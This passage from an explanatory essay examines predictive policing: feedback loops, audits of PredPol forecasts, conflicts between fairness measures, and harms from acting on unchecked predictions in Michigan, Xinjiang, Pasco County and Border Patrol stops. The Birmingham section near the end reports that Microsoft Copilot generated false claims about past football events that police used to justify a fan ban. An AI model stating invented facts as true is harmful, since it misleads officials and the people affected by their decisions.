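Akpinar and colleagues summarise three of these case studies, which mainly concern person-based scoring. The one on Maricopa County, Arizona, also involved place-based software. Biased policing against the county's Latino residents has been documented, and police in two of its cities, Mesa and Glendale, used forecasting systems. Richardson and colleagues could not establish how much the tainted records had affected the forecasts, because nobody had disclosed exactly which data the systems used.

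These cases show a serious risk, but not a measured effect on patrols. P. Jeffrey Brantingham, a co-founder of PredPol, tried to estimate how sensitive the software would be to altered crime data. As Semsar and colleagues describe it, he removed between 2% and 20% of the crimes from a real dataset, as if officers had downgraded them, and in another test added crimes in the same proportions. The model's settings changed noticeably only when he removed a large number of crimes, but adding 10% was enough to change them. This is mildly reassuring about small errors, but less informative about a department that targets one community for years, because the model's settings could stay much the same while its prediction boxes moved to that community's streets.

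The urn correction would not help much with false records. It gives less weight to offences discovered in places that officers visit often, so an invented offence on a rarely patrolled street would count for more than a real one on a heavily patrolled street. Police would have to find and remove the false records.

### What happens on real streets

The urn model is mathematical, and the Oakland, Bogotá, Chapman and Baltimore results all come from simulations, so they show what could happen under certain assumptions. No published study seems to have followed a working system long enough to observe the full loop, in which patrols create records, the records change the forecasts, and the forecasts send patrols back to the same areas.

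The best field evidence covers part of that cycle. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people, where PredPol chose 24 boxes per district for each shift. In November 2019 the police added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes being forecast, which changed the boxes officers received. The software kept calculating the old set without showing it to officers, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers knew about with similar ones that they didn't.

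When officers were given the boxes, serious property and violent crime in them fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, or nearly 30%, with no sign that crime had moved to adjacent areas. This suggests that patrols deter crime, but it isn't evidence that software chooses better places than an ordinary hot-spot map does.

For these crimes the loop seems to run in reverse, moving patrols away from a place rather than sending ever more officers to it. A successful patrol reduces burglary reports, so the box falls in the ranking and the patrol moves on, which may let the burglars return. This is still a flaw, because the software may underrate the risk on a street that is quiet only because police keep visiting it.

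Calls about gunfire, by contrast, rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, roughly doubling the rate for a typical box. PredPol's data in this jurisdiction included these calls, so patrols were adding to the records used for the next forecast. Jabri suggests that residents may be more willing to call when officers are nearby, or that officers hear the shots and call them in. Either explanation weakens the vendors' reply, because even records of crimes that the public reports can depend on where police are.

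Recorded traffic incidents may also have risen, as we would expect for offences that officers mostly discover themselves. The evidence for this was weaker, and PredPol did not use traffic records. Patrols seem to have prevented about six serious crimes for every gunfire call they added, so their net effect in this jurisdiction was probably to lower the boxes in the ranking. A department that forecast disorder or drug offences might see the opposite. Jabri had no data on where police cars went, and so inferred the effect of patrols from whether officers had received the boxes.

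Patrols do not always create many records. In an experiment in Pittsburgh that Akpinar and colleagues describe, officers made only 4 arrests during about 20,000 visits to predicted hot spots. Serious violent crime fell by 34% in the temporary hot spots and 24% in the chronic ones. Officers who patrol mainly to be seen produce much less data for the software to learn from than officers who search everyone they meet.

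Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler's *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* used a Los Angeles trial that compared PredPol with human analysts. Police made more arrests in the predicted boxes, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the amount of crime there. This is some evidence that the software did not lead to many extra arrests. But the trial compared one day's patrols with another's, so it could not show what would happen after years of retraining the software. It also covered only burglary and vehicle crime, for which the feedback loop should be weak.

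The evidence indicates that a runaway feedback loop is a serious risk for offences that police discover themselves, but much less of a risk for crimes that victims report. Unequal reporting is probably the bigger problem for software like PredPol's.

Police could check for both by using records they didn't create. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) points to research that combines police, hospital and ambulance data to find lasting hot spots of violence. A stabbing victim may avoid the police but still need a doctor. There is no equivalent for burglary, because its victims don't usually need medical care.

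Police who have only their own records can still check them for anomalies. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a method that groups areas with similar crime patterns and checks whether each area's reporting profile matches the rest of its group. An area might stand out because its residents don't trust the police, because officers classify offences differently there, or simply because it is unusual. The method can't tell which explanation is right, so someone would still have to ask the people who live there.

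## Do predictions treat racial and social groups unequally?

Predictions can affect racial and social groups unequally even before a feedback loop develops. How unequal they look depends on whether researchers count the forecasts for each group's neighbourhoods, the arrests that follow, or the harmless people a tool flags. The same system can do well on one measure and badly on another, which is one reason critics and vendors often fail to address each other's claims.

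### Where PredPol's forecasts fell

Plainfield's was one of 38 American police and sheriff's departments whose PredPol forecasts turned up on an unsecured server. The Markup (2021), working with the technology news site Gizmodo, analysed 5.9 million of these forecasts, made between February 2018 and January 2021. The journalists counted the forecasts in each census block group, an area with about 1,600 residents on average. They compared the residents of the most-targeted 5% and the least-targeted 5% of block groups with the jurisdiction's whole population.

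| Group | Jurisdictions where its share was above average in the most-targeted areas | Jurisdictions where its share was above average in the least-targeted areas |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 of 38 | 6 of 38 |
| Latino residents | 21 of 38 | 7 of 38 |
| White residents | 8 of 38 | 28 of 38 |

These are the lowest counts that the census's margins of error allow. In 27 jurisdictions, low-income households also made up an above-average share of the most-targeted areas.

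The typical difference was moderate. On average, the Black share was 28% higher in the most-targeted areas than in the jurisdiction as a whole, so a city that was 20% Black would have most-targeted areas that were about 26% Black. The difference was far larger in some places, such as Portage, Michigan, where the Black share was at least seven times the city's average. Forecasts rose with the share of low-income households and fell with the share of White residents, and the two correlations were about equally strong. The audit did not separate the effects of poverty from those of race.

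A block group is much larger than a PredPol box, so these averages can mislead in either direction. In 36 of 46 majority-White block groups with stable populations, the forecasts fell most often on blocks with more Black or Latino residents. Chance alone would have produced this pattern in about 23. But in Farmers Branch, Texas, many forecasts were for the car parks of shops and sports fields in affluent White neighbourhoods, and the audit counted them as targeting the people who lived nearby.

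Brian MacDonald, the company's chief executive, called the data incomplete and erroneous, partly because it contained test reports that departments never received. The journalists had already removed forecasts from outside each department's contract dates. MacDonald also argued that the software had no data on residents' race, and that some areas got more forecasts because people there reported more crime. The audit can't refute that explanation, because it did not compare the forecasts with local crime rates. An area with more burglaries might correctly get more forecasts.

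Differences in reporting could explain part of the gap. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) cites federal surveys in which people earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12% less often than people earning $25,000 or less. White victims of violence were also less likely to go to the police than Black or Latino victims. Some of the differences in forecasts are much larger. In Elgin, Illinois, PredPol made 2,900 predictions in 29 months for a low-income housing complex called Buena Vista, and 154 for a majority-White area four miles away. A 12% difference in reporting cannot produce a 19-fold difference in reported crime, but it could still have a large effect on forecasts, because a slightly lower count can keep a street off the list of predicted locations every day.

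Elgin's data also went beyond victims' reports. The deputy police chief, Adam Schuessler, said that the algorithm used arrests at the complex along with emergency calls, and he described the result as "policing bias-by-proxy". Four departments also used PredPol to forecast drug crime, against the company's advice. One of them, in Piscataway, New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 drug crime predictions, and its chief did not recall any instruction to leave drugs out.

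A patrol can be both protection, as MacDonald sees it, and exposure to police, as it is treated in the audit. A 2019 study cited by The Markup found that a surge of police into New York hot spots lowered the school performance of Black boys who lived there. A car that drives through twice a shift may not cause such harm, but the forecasts did not specify which kind of policing officers should use.

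### Who was arrested in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles trial, in which officers got boxes from the algorithm on some days and from an analyst on others, offers a different measure. Brantingham and colleagues compared the race of the people whom officers arrested on the two kinds of day. These shares come from their counts, added up across the three divisions:

| | Black | Latino | White | Arrests |
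|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole divisions, analyst days | 41% | 45% | 14% | 5,470 |
| Whole divisions, algorithm days | 41% | 46% | 13% | 5,325 |
| Inside the boxes, analyst days | 49% | 40% | 12% | 169 |
| Inside the boxes, algorithm days | 56% | 34% | 10% | 326 |

The near-identical figures for whole divisions offer only limited reassurance, because just 3% of arrests on analyst days and 6% on algorithm days happened inside the boxes. Even a large change inside the boxes would barely have changed the division totals.

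Inside the boxes, the Black share of arrests was seven percentage points higher with the algorithm. Chance could easily explain the racial differences, according to the researchers' test, which makes like-for-like comparisons within each division. But by a rough calculation, the trial could reliably detect only a shift of about 13 points or more, so although it found no evidence of bias, it could not rule out a fair amount of it.

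The study also had no comparison with ordinary patrols, so it could not detect any bias that the algorithm and the analysts shared. It could not detect unequal stops and searches that ended without an arrest either. Los Angeles officers had about 1.5 million contacts with the public a year, and only 1.6% were arrests. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the software might have led to more stops and searches without more arrests, though they think this unlikely. They add that their results cannot show whether the arrests themselves were biased. They expected worse results from systems that use personal information or forecast crimes that officers have discretion over.

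This is consistent with the audit of 38 departments. Software can send officers mainly to Black and Latino neighbourhoods without changing whom they arrest, if analysts were already sending them to similar places.

### The dispute in Britain

Amnesty International's *Automated racism*, published in February 2025, found that at least 33 British police forces had used predictive tools. According to Computer Weekly's *UK police forces ‘supercharging racism’ with predictive policing*, 32 of them had forecast places and 11 had scored people. Amnesty argued that stop-and-search and intelligence records contain bias against poor and minority communities, so forecasts built on them are "highly likely" to repeat it. This is a good reason to test the tools, but the argument is based on their input data, not on measurements of their output. Amnesty's UK chief executive, Sacha Deshmukh, overstated the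 case by saying the systems decide who is a criminal "purely" on skin colour or background, since the tools Amnesty describes also use facts such as a person's associates, drug use and mental health.

The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that the public would expect police to concentrate on areas with the most reported crime. This is a reasonable defence of hotspot patrols based on victims' reports, but it does not answer the objections to stop-and-search data or to scoring individuals. The council acknowledged that stop and search can do harm, particularly to Black people, and pointed to its Police Race Action Plan, which requires forces to "explain or reform" racial disparities. It also said that the plan includes an action on data ethics, but Jorgensen and colleagues find that the plan does not cover the rapid adoption of new technology and the bias that might come with it.

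### Are officers any fairer without software?

A tool that treats groups unequally may still be no worse than the officers it assists, who would remain if the software were withdrawn. Brantingham and colleagues cite dozens of studies of racial bias in traffic stops, street searches, drug arrests and the use of force, most of which did not involve algorithms. The Markup found that police arrested Black people at a higher rate than White people in 26 of the 29 PredPol jurisdictions with usable figures.

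Much of the bias in software may also come from people. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that trained a program on its past admissions decisions in the 1980s. The program discriminated against women and people from immigrant backgrounds because the staff had done so.

Some evidence suggests that formal scores can make justice less harsh. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in Virginia that randomly assigned pretrial agencies to use guidelines based on a risk tool. Defendants handled by those agencies were nearly twice as likely to be released, and the people released were less risky on average. In a Philadelphia trial, a risk tool reduced the burden on people on parole without a significant rise in reoffending. These trials concern courts and parole, and lighter treatment overall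 need not mean equal treatment. But they show why a police tool should be compared with what officers would do without it.

That comparison doesn't settle the matter in the software's favour, because a biased sergeant affects one district while PredPol's algorithm served dozens of departments. Officers also still choose whom to stop when they reach a box, so their bias may add to the software's instead of being replaced by it. But the audit of 38 departments supports Ratcliffe's point that people can inspect an algorithm's predictions but not a sergeant's hunch.

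### Why leaving out race isn't enough

Facts other than race can carry much of the same information, and researchers call these facts proxies. Because of proxies, PredPol was wrong to maintain that leaving out race "eliminates the possibility" of civil rights violations.

Postcodes can act as a proxy for race. Suppose a city has equal numbers of Black and White residents, but 80% of the Black residents live in the north and 80% of the White residents live in the south. A model that adds points for a northern postcode doesn't use race as an input, yet it adds points for four Black people for every White one. Data on associates can have a similar effect, because friends and relatives often share a background. Essex Police's knife-crime model used such data, according to Computer Weekly, so one man's arrest could affect how police see his cousin.

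Prior stops are a more troubling input, because police decide whom to stop. The Markup found that officers in Salisbury, Maryland, stopped Black people at twice the rate of White people. A model that counts stops would give the average Black resident there twice as many points for stops as the average White resident, even if both groups behaved identically.

Developers could also remove the proxies, but they would soon run out of useful information. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that legitimate risk factors uncorrelated with race are hard to find.

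Ignoring race can make a score less fair. If police stop Black people twice as often for the same behaviour, three stops are weaker evidence against a Black man than against a White one. A model given data on race could learn to discount the Black man's stops, but without that data it would count them equally for both men. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) argue more generally, in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, that excluding group membership can throw away valuable information. Police also need data on race to check for disparities, whether or not the model uses it. PredPol's files had none, so the journalists had to add it from the census.

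### Why fairness measures conflict

The Chicago Sun-Times found that 85% of the people with the highest scores on Chicago's Strategic Subject List were Black men. This could reflect biased records, a real difference in the risk of being involved in a shooting, or both. Testing the scores for errors may not settle the question, because there is more than one way to count errors and a tool usually can't pass every test.

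This problem became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score defendants. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that a high-risk score was right about equally often for both groups. Both claims were true, and Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that the disparity ProPublica found followed directly from the equality Northpointe defended, because 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the White defendants had a record of reoffending within two years.

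The reason is a formula that links the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless people who get flagged, to the base rate p:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × share of true cases caught

Suppose a tool predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 1,000 people each. Recorded reoffending is 50% in group A and 30% in group B. In both groups, 60% of the people the tool flags go on to reoffend (its precision), and it flags 60% of those who reoffend.

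| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| Harmless people flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Harmless people in total | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but people who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to group A. Group A has more reoffenders, so more of its members are flagged. Because the same share of flags is wrong in each group, group A also has more false alarms, and these are spread over fewer people who would not reoffend.

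The developers could raise the threshold for group A until its false positive rate was also 17%. If precision stayed at 60%, the tool would then flag only 26% of group A's reoffenders. In practice, precision would probably rise, so a flag would be stronger evidence against someone in group A than against someone in group B. The conflict disappears only if the groups have the same base rate or the tool produces no false positives.

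An officer who acts on a flag has good reason to want equal precision across groups, because a flag is then equally likely to be correct whichever group the person belongs to. A harmless resident has more reason to care about the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless people who get flagged. Which measure should take priority can't be settled mathematically, and Chouldechova accordingly describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

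The argument also relies on recorded reoffending, which can differ from actual reoffending. Suppose half of each group reoffends, but police miss two fifths of the reoffenders in group B and none in group A. If the tool flags the missed reoffenders at the same rate as people who don't reoffend, its true precision is 71% in group B and still 60% in group A. The false positive rates remain 17% in group B and 40% in group A, and a difference in behaviour can no longer explain the gap. A vendor who tested the tool against police records would find equal precision and might report in good faith that it was fair.

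### Remedies and their costs

Developers can build a fairness constraint into a model. Wu and colleagues describe ways to relabel or reweight past cases, to penalise the model in training when it treats groups differently, and to change some of its results afterwards. They suggest allowing small differences between groups' rates of missed cases, because making the rates exactly equal would reduce accuracy more. Someone still has to decide which groups to compare. Combining race, sex, religion and country of origin can produce hundreds of groups, and a tool that treats Black and White people equally overall could still be unfair to young Black women.

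Another option is to set a different threshold for each group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that, under several common definitions of fairness, this rule best protects public safety. For example, a court might detain White defendants who score above 4 and Black defendants who score above 6. The drawback is that a White defendant who scores 5 is detained while a Black defendant who scores 6 is released. Without a fairness constraint, the safest rule is a single threshold for everyone. These results assume the risk estimates are accurate and count only immediate effects. If biased records inflate Black defendants' scores, a higher threshold might just correct the error.

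Group thresholds also face a legal obstacle in the United States. American lawyers distinguish disparate impact, where a neutral rule affects groups unequally, from disparate treatment, where similar people are treated differently because of their group. According to Wu and colleagues, many anti-discrimination laws there assume that similar individuals should get similar treatment. Group thresholds that reduce disparate impact could therefore count as disparate treatment.

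Discrimination law may offer less protection to social groups than to racial ones. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that most anti-discrimination statutes cover only listed characteristics, such as skin colour. Many of these statutes might not cover a score that burdened poor people of every background equally.

Place-based software can spread patrols more evenly without data on anyone's race. HunchLab's creator, Robert Cheetham, told The Markup that his company evened out the number of predictions each neighbourhood received. In 2018 a team led by one of PredPol's founders estimated that their algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as White residents. The team found an adjustment that reduced the disparity but made the forecasts less accurate, though still "potentially more accurate" than human ones. PredPol did not adopt it. MacDonald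 argued that the adjustment would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods where people were most often victims.

Police can also keep the score but change how they respond to it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest offering social services to people awaiting trial, or supervising them instead of detaining them. An offer of help does little harm to a wrongly flagged person, so it would not need a separate threshold for each group. But police may also use the same list of flagged people to choose targets, as they did in Chicago.

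Some objections to scoring people would remain even after all of these remedies. Jorgensen and colleagues brought together 15 police staff, 11 community representatives and 4 academics in Britain to judge possible uses of AI, with particular attention to racial bias. The three groups that rated hotspot mapping all considered it a medium risk, acceptable only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. The four that rated risk assessment of individuals all rejected it, and they objected more to predicting a person's offending at all than to how a tool might do it. The organisers recruited mainly people already working on racial disparities, so the results may not reflect wider opinion among the police or the public.

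## What happens when police act on a prediction that nobody has checked?

Even an accurate tool flags many harmless people, so it matters a lot whether someone checks a flag before police act on it. Police can use software as a minor input to a decision, automate the decision entirely, or do anything in between.

| Level | What the software does | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Offers a score or a map | Weigh it against what else they know | HART forecasts for custody officers in Durham |
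| Default recommendation | Sets the expected action | Comply unless they have a reason not to | Directed patrols that supervisors track to completion |
| Nominal sign-off | Picks the target | Carry out the action without examining the grounds | Home visits in Pasco County, Florida |
| Fully automatic action | Picks the target and triggers the consequence | Nothing, unless someone complains | Fraud findings by Michigan's unemployment agency |

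A police force can move down this table without changing its software. The boxes in the Los Angeles trial were close to advice, because officers visited them when they had time. If supervisors start asking about missed visits, the same boxes become a default. If officers then stop looking at the reasons for the predictions, or never receive any, their approval is only nominal.

Fully automatic coercion seems to be rare in policing, partly because software cannot knock on a door or search a car. Unchecked reliance, in which an officer carries out the stop or visit without asking whether the prediction is right, is much more common. Software can issue a fine or cut a benefit without an officer, which is why the clearest fully automatic case comes from a benefits agency.

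### What a missing check costs

When police act on an unchecked prediction, nobody has compared it with facts that the software didn't have. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* mentions a Florida case in which police jailed someone after a false facial-recognition match, despite evidence that the person had been hundreds of miles from the crime. Police can also act on an unchecked forecast despite evidence against it, although facial recognition is not itself forecasting.

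The person also loses the chance to contest the suspicion. If an officer tells a driver that a witness saw his car outside a burgled shop, the driver can produce a receipt from another town. He can't rebut "the system picked you" in this way, and he can't even try if the officer gives a different reason for the stop.

It also becomes harder to say who is responsible. The analyst only passed on a lead, and the officer only trusted it.

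A program can repeat one mistake across many cases. If a sergeant wrongly thinks that rental cars are a sign of drug dealing, a colleague may correct her. A program with the same rule applies it to every car in the database, and the mistake goes uncorrected if nobody checks the results.

### Fraud findings with no human involved

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, software that issued findings of fraud after comparing what benefit claimants and their employers had reported. Michigan's experience shows what can happen when nobody looks at a case before the penalty, although MiDAS judged past conduct instead of predicting crime, and the agency is not a police force.

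When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used. If a claimant did not answer within about ten days, the software could treat the silence as fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back, with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds.

The software could make simple errors, such as spreading a person's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter. Suppose a woman earned $6,000 in the first six weeks, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven. Spread over 13 weeks, her pay comes to $462 a week, so she appears to have hidden earnings in every week of her claim. A clerk who looked up her last day at work would have seen the mistake.

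Michigan stopped the automatic findings in 2015 and later reviewed them. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported these results:

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

An earlier review of 22,427 automatic findings had found an even higher error rate, 93%. The larger review implies that the software alone made about 34,000 false findings, with nearly 10,000 more in cases that a person had handled. Human involvement may have reduced the error rate, but the agency did not assign cases at random, so staff may have had the clearer ones. It was still a poor safeguard, since 44% of the fraud findings in those cases were wrong. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had wrongly accused.

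### Checks that could not clear anyone

Police in Xinjiang investigated the people their software flagged, but often without trying to find out whether they had committed a crime. The software, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and sends officers the names of people to investigate. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the officers' app in 2019 and found that it treated lawful behaviour, such as using a lot of electricity or avoiding the front door, as suspicious.

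According to a Chinese government bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform produced 24,412 names in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. The bulletin reports that officials sent 15,683 of these people, or 64%, to re-education camps and put another 706 in criminal detention. The Chinese government called the leaked documents fabricated.

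Officers questioned people and filled in forms, so the process formally had plenty of human involvement. But another leaked order, about users of a file-sharing app called Zapya, required officials to send people to the camps if they could not rule out suspicion, so an officer who found no evidence of a crime could still detain someone.

Human Rights Watch later examined a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. The platform had flagged one woman for links to a "sensitive" country because she had received four calls from a foreign number. A researcher called the number and reached her sister. Police could have made the same call, but it might not have helped her, because they treated contact with relatives abroad as a danger in itself.

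The authorities had already chosen a mass campaign against Uyghurs and other Muslims. The platform helped them find people to detain, but it did not cause these detentions. Having a person check the predictions protects people only if the checker is free to let them go.

### Home visits in Pasco County

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, scored residents on their criminal records and labelled some of the highest scorers "prolific offenders". The Tampa Bay Times reported in 2020 that people got points for arrests even when prosecutors had dropped the charges. Deputies repeatedly visited the labelled residents at home, without needing evidence of any particular offence.

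The visits also affected their families. Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program to Settle Lawsuit* (2024) describes how deputies harassed Darlene Deegan, whose son was addicted to opioids, for three years. They came day after day to ask where he was, and she built up $3,000 in fines for petty code violations. In FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*, Robert Jones said deputies had come to his home hundreds of times in a year. They arrested his teenage son 16 times and Jones six times, once over uncut grass and once over the house numbers on a home he rented.

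Repeated visits by deputies can make a wrong prediction look right. The deputies will eventually find long grass or a family quarrel, and if they make an arrest, a score that counts arrests will go up. An unchecked flag can therefore start a feedback loop for a single household.

According to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff’s Office Agrees To End ‘Predictive Policing’ Program*, the same programme could label schoolchildren "at risk" for getting one D grade in a semester, being absent three or four times in a quarter, or having been the victim of a personal crime.

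Deegan, Jones and two other residents sued in 2021 with the help of the Institute for Justice, a non-profit law firm. The firm's *Complaint* (2021) quotes a former deputy who said the policy was to make people's lives "miserable until they move or sue".

The case ended in December 2024, just before trial. In *Case Closed*, the law firm's announcement, Wilson (2024) wrote that the sheriff had admitted repeated constitutional violations. The Institute for Justice's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) concedes less. It acknowledges that deputies' visits, some of them at night, went beyond the ordinary freedom to knock on someone's door and interfered with family life and personal liberty, but the sheriff still denied liability. The court had earlier found that the written policies were not unconstitutional on their face, and it never ruled on how deputies had applied them to these families.

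The four plaintiffs received $105,000 between them and had to pay their own legal costs. The sheriff said he had ended the programme and promised not to bring back anything similar, and the court kept the power to enforce the agreement. The agreement came more than eight years after the visits Jones described.

### Traffic stops with a hidden reason

The Associated Press investigation *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) describes a national network of license-plate cameras and an algorithm that flags unusual routes, which US Border Patrol agents then inspect. An agent who finds a route suspicious can tip off local police, who look for a traffic violation and stop the car.

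Two people have now made a check, but neither has found evidence that the driver is carrying drugs. The agent has confirmed only that the route looks odd, and the local officer has confirmed only that the driver was speeding or had illegal window tint.

In February 2025, an officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving at 50 mph in a 45 mph zone. Border Patrol had asked for the stop. Gutierrez Lugo worked for a small firm that takes parcels from immigrant communities to families in Mexico. He agreed to a search, and officers found no contraband but did find thousands of dollars in cash, so the officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering. His supervisor said that the money came from customers, who usually paid in cash.

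Prosecutors never charged Gutierrez Lugo and dropped an attempt to seize the money, truck and trailer. The firm's owner estimates he spent $20,000 on lawyers. A call to the firm might have cleared this up at the roadside.

Estimates of how often such stops find anything vary widely. A former agent in California told Tau and Burke that 85% of stops turned up contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official in another area knew of no successful interdictions based on plate patterns alone. In 2022, sheriff's deputies near San Antonio held a Houston man, Alek Schott, for more than an hour after an overnight business trip and found nothing in his car. One of the deputies, Joel Babb, said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". Schott's lawyers took this to mean that most of the department's searches find nothing suspicious.

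In 100 stops, these figures would mean 85 finds, 10 or perhaps none. Outsiders have little chance of learning which is right, because police often record the stops as ordinary traffic enforcement. Babb testified that he would write "subsequent to prior knowledge" in a report to indicate a tip without revealing much about it. Former officials say Border Patrol has proposed dropping charges to avoid disclosing details of its cameras. Its parent agency, Customs and Border Protection, says a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework" governs the plate readers.

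Some Border Patrol units also use financial data. *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (Cox, 404 Media, 2026) identified two Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, in Spokane, Washington, and Laredo, Texas. In May 2026 a Montana highway patrolman stopped Kyle Olson and told him it was because his license plate was partly obstructed. In fact, an agent on the Spokane team had sent the patrol a tip about Olson's finances. The agent had seen activity "commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity", according to a document quoted in Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units* (2026).

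Olson did have marijuana in the car, which he said came from a licensed farm in California where he worked. Police charged him with driving under the influence and later with possession with intent to distribute. The tip was right in a sense, but one success doesn't show how many other drivers police stopped for no good reason. Olson found out about the tip only because prosecutors had to give him documents for his defence. A driver whom police search and release gets no such documents, so the people with the best grounds for complaint are the least likely to learn that a tip led to the stop.

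It is unclear how much software contributes to this work. The document describes an agent reviewing databases, and Gizmodo reports that he also looked at Olson's criminal history, but Techdirt assumes that the government feeds bank records in bulk into an algorithm. Customs and Border Protection would not tell 404 Media what financial activity it monitors or whether it gets warrants. EPIC, an American privacy group, argues in its analysis *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* that lawmakers should restrict the practice.

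### False intelligence in Birmingham

When West Midlands Police pushed for a ban on fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv, officers used false statements that Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, had generated about past events. Commanders used these statements to support their own prediction that the fans would cause disorder. The case is not predictive policing, because Copilot's output was not a forecast.

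Maccabi were due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The force wanted to keep Maccabi's fans away, largely because of violence around the club's match in Amsterdam a year earlier. On 10 October a senior commander wrote to the Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on public events, to justify keeping them away. On 16 October the group decided on the ban. After public criticism, police wrote a longer report so that the group could reconsider the ban on 24 October.

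Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary, lists eight inaccuracies in that report. These are four of them:

| What police wrote | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| 5,000 officers policed the disorder in Amsterdam | Dutch police said 1,200 |
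| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Someone, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw a Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Cooke traced only the West Ham match to Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs who saw later evidence, found that some of the main claims about Amsterdam also began with a Copilot query. Some of this material was already in the letter of 10 October, before the ban. People made at least one of the other errors. Craig Guildford, then chief constable, admitted that the figure of 5,000 officers was a "professional assumption".

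Many people handled these claims, but none checked them properly. A staff member did the research, senior officers wrote and approved the report, and the advisory group accepted the force's recommendation. Some of the material never went through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the match had no part in the report. Anyone could have looked up the West Ham match in a list of fixtures.

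Cooke blames confirmation bias. The false claims fitted what commanders already believed about the fans, so nobody had much reason to doubt them. The MPs agreed and added that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence".

Copilot probably did not cause the ban by itself. Two days before the letter, police had asked the group to review the away fans' attendance, and they had credible intelligence that some local people were calling on others to arm themselves against the visitors. The force's oral briefing on 16 October did not repeat the false claims, although Cooke points out that commanders would have had them in mind.

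Guildford told MPs in December that the West Ham claim had not come from an AI search, and in January that his force did not use AI. He corrected this six days later, and the MPs accepted that he had not meant to mislead them. He stepped down that month, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026). In August 2026 the IOPC, the police watchdog for England and Wales, announced that it was investigating him, three officers and the staff member. It has not yet decided whether any of them has a case to answer.

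A forecast that a man will commit a robbery next year is harder to check than a football fixture, because nobody can look up the outcome in advance. Officers can check only the records behind the forecast and whether other evidence supports it.

### Are automatic rules fairer because they are consistent?

Defenders of automation can reply that human judgement is inconsistent. Two sergeants may treat the same suspect differently, and either may decide differently at the end of a long shift. A fixed rule always gives the same result for the same record. If reviewers add only their own moods and prejudices, removing the reviewers could make decisions fairer.

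This is a good argument against careless review, but a consistent system can still be inaccurate. MiDAS could apply the same rules to every claimant and still be wrong about most of those it accused. A rule also treats people alike only if their records are alike, so it repeats any bias in whom police stop.

Consistent errors also fall on the same people. Suppose police have five encounters with each of 1,000 harmless people and wrongly search them in 20% of those encounters. That makes 1,000 wrongful searches, however the decisions are made. If officers make the decisions and their mistakes are random, the searches fall on about 670 people, most of whom are searched once or twice. If a rule determines the searches and the records don't change, the same 200 people are searched five times each. The result with real officers would be somewhere in between, because they share some prejudices.

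An automated system's consistency makes its mistakes easier to correct once someone discovers them. Michigan could review tens of thousands of findings because they came from one system, whereas no agency could review the hunches of a thousand sergeants that way. But this advantage depends on someone measuring the system's errors, and Michigan's software ran for nearly two years before the state stopped it.

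The argument is therefore strongest where a mistake does little harm and is easy to undo. After a burglary, a force could automatically send advice about locks to every home within 400 metres. Most of those homes would never have been burgled, but a needless letter does hardly any harm, and a fixed rule would not leave out streets that officers dislike. Software could also divide spare patrol time among similar areas, provided that officers only drive through, because a mistake could do much more harm if they stopped and searched people there.

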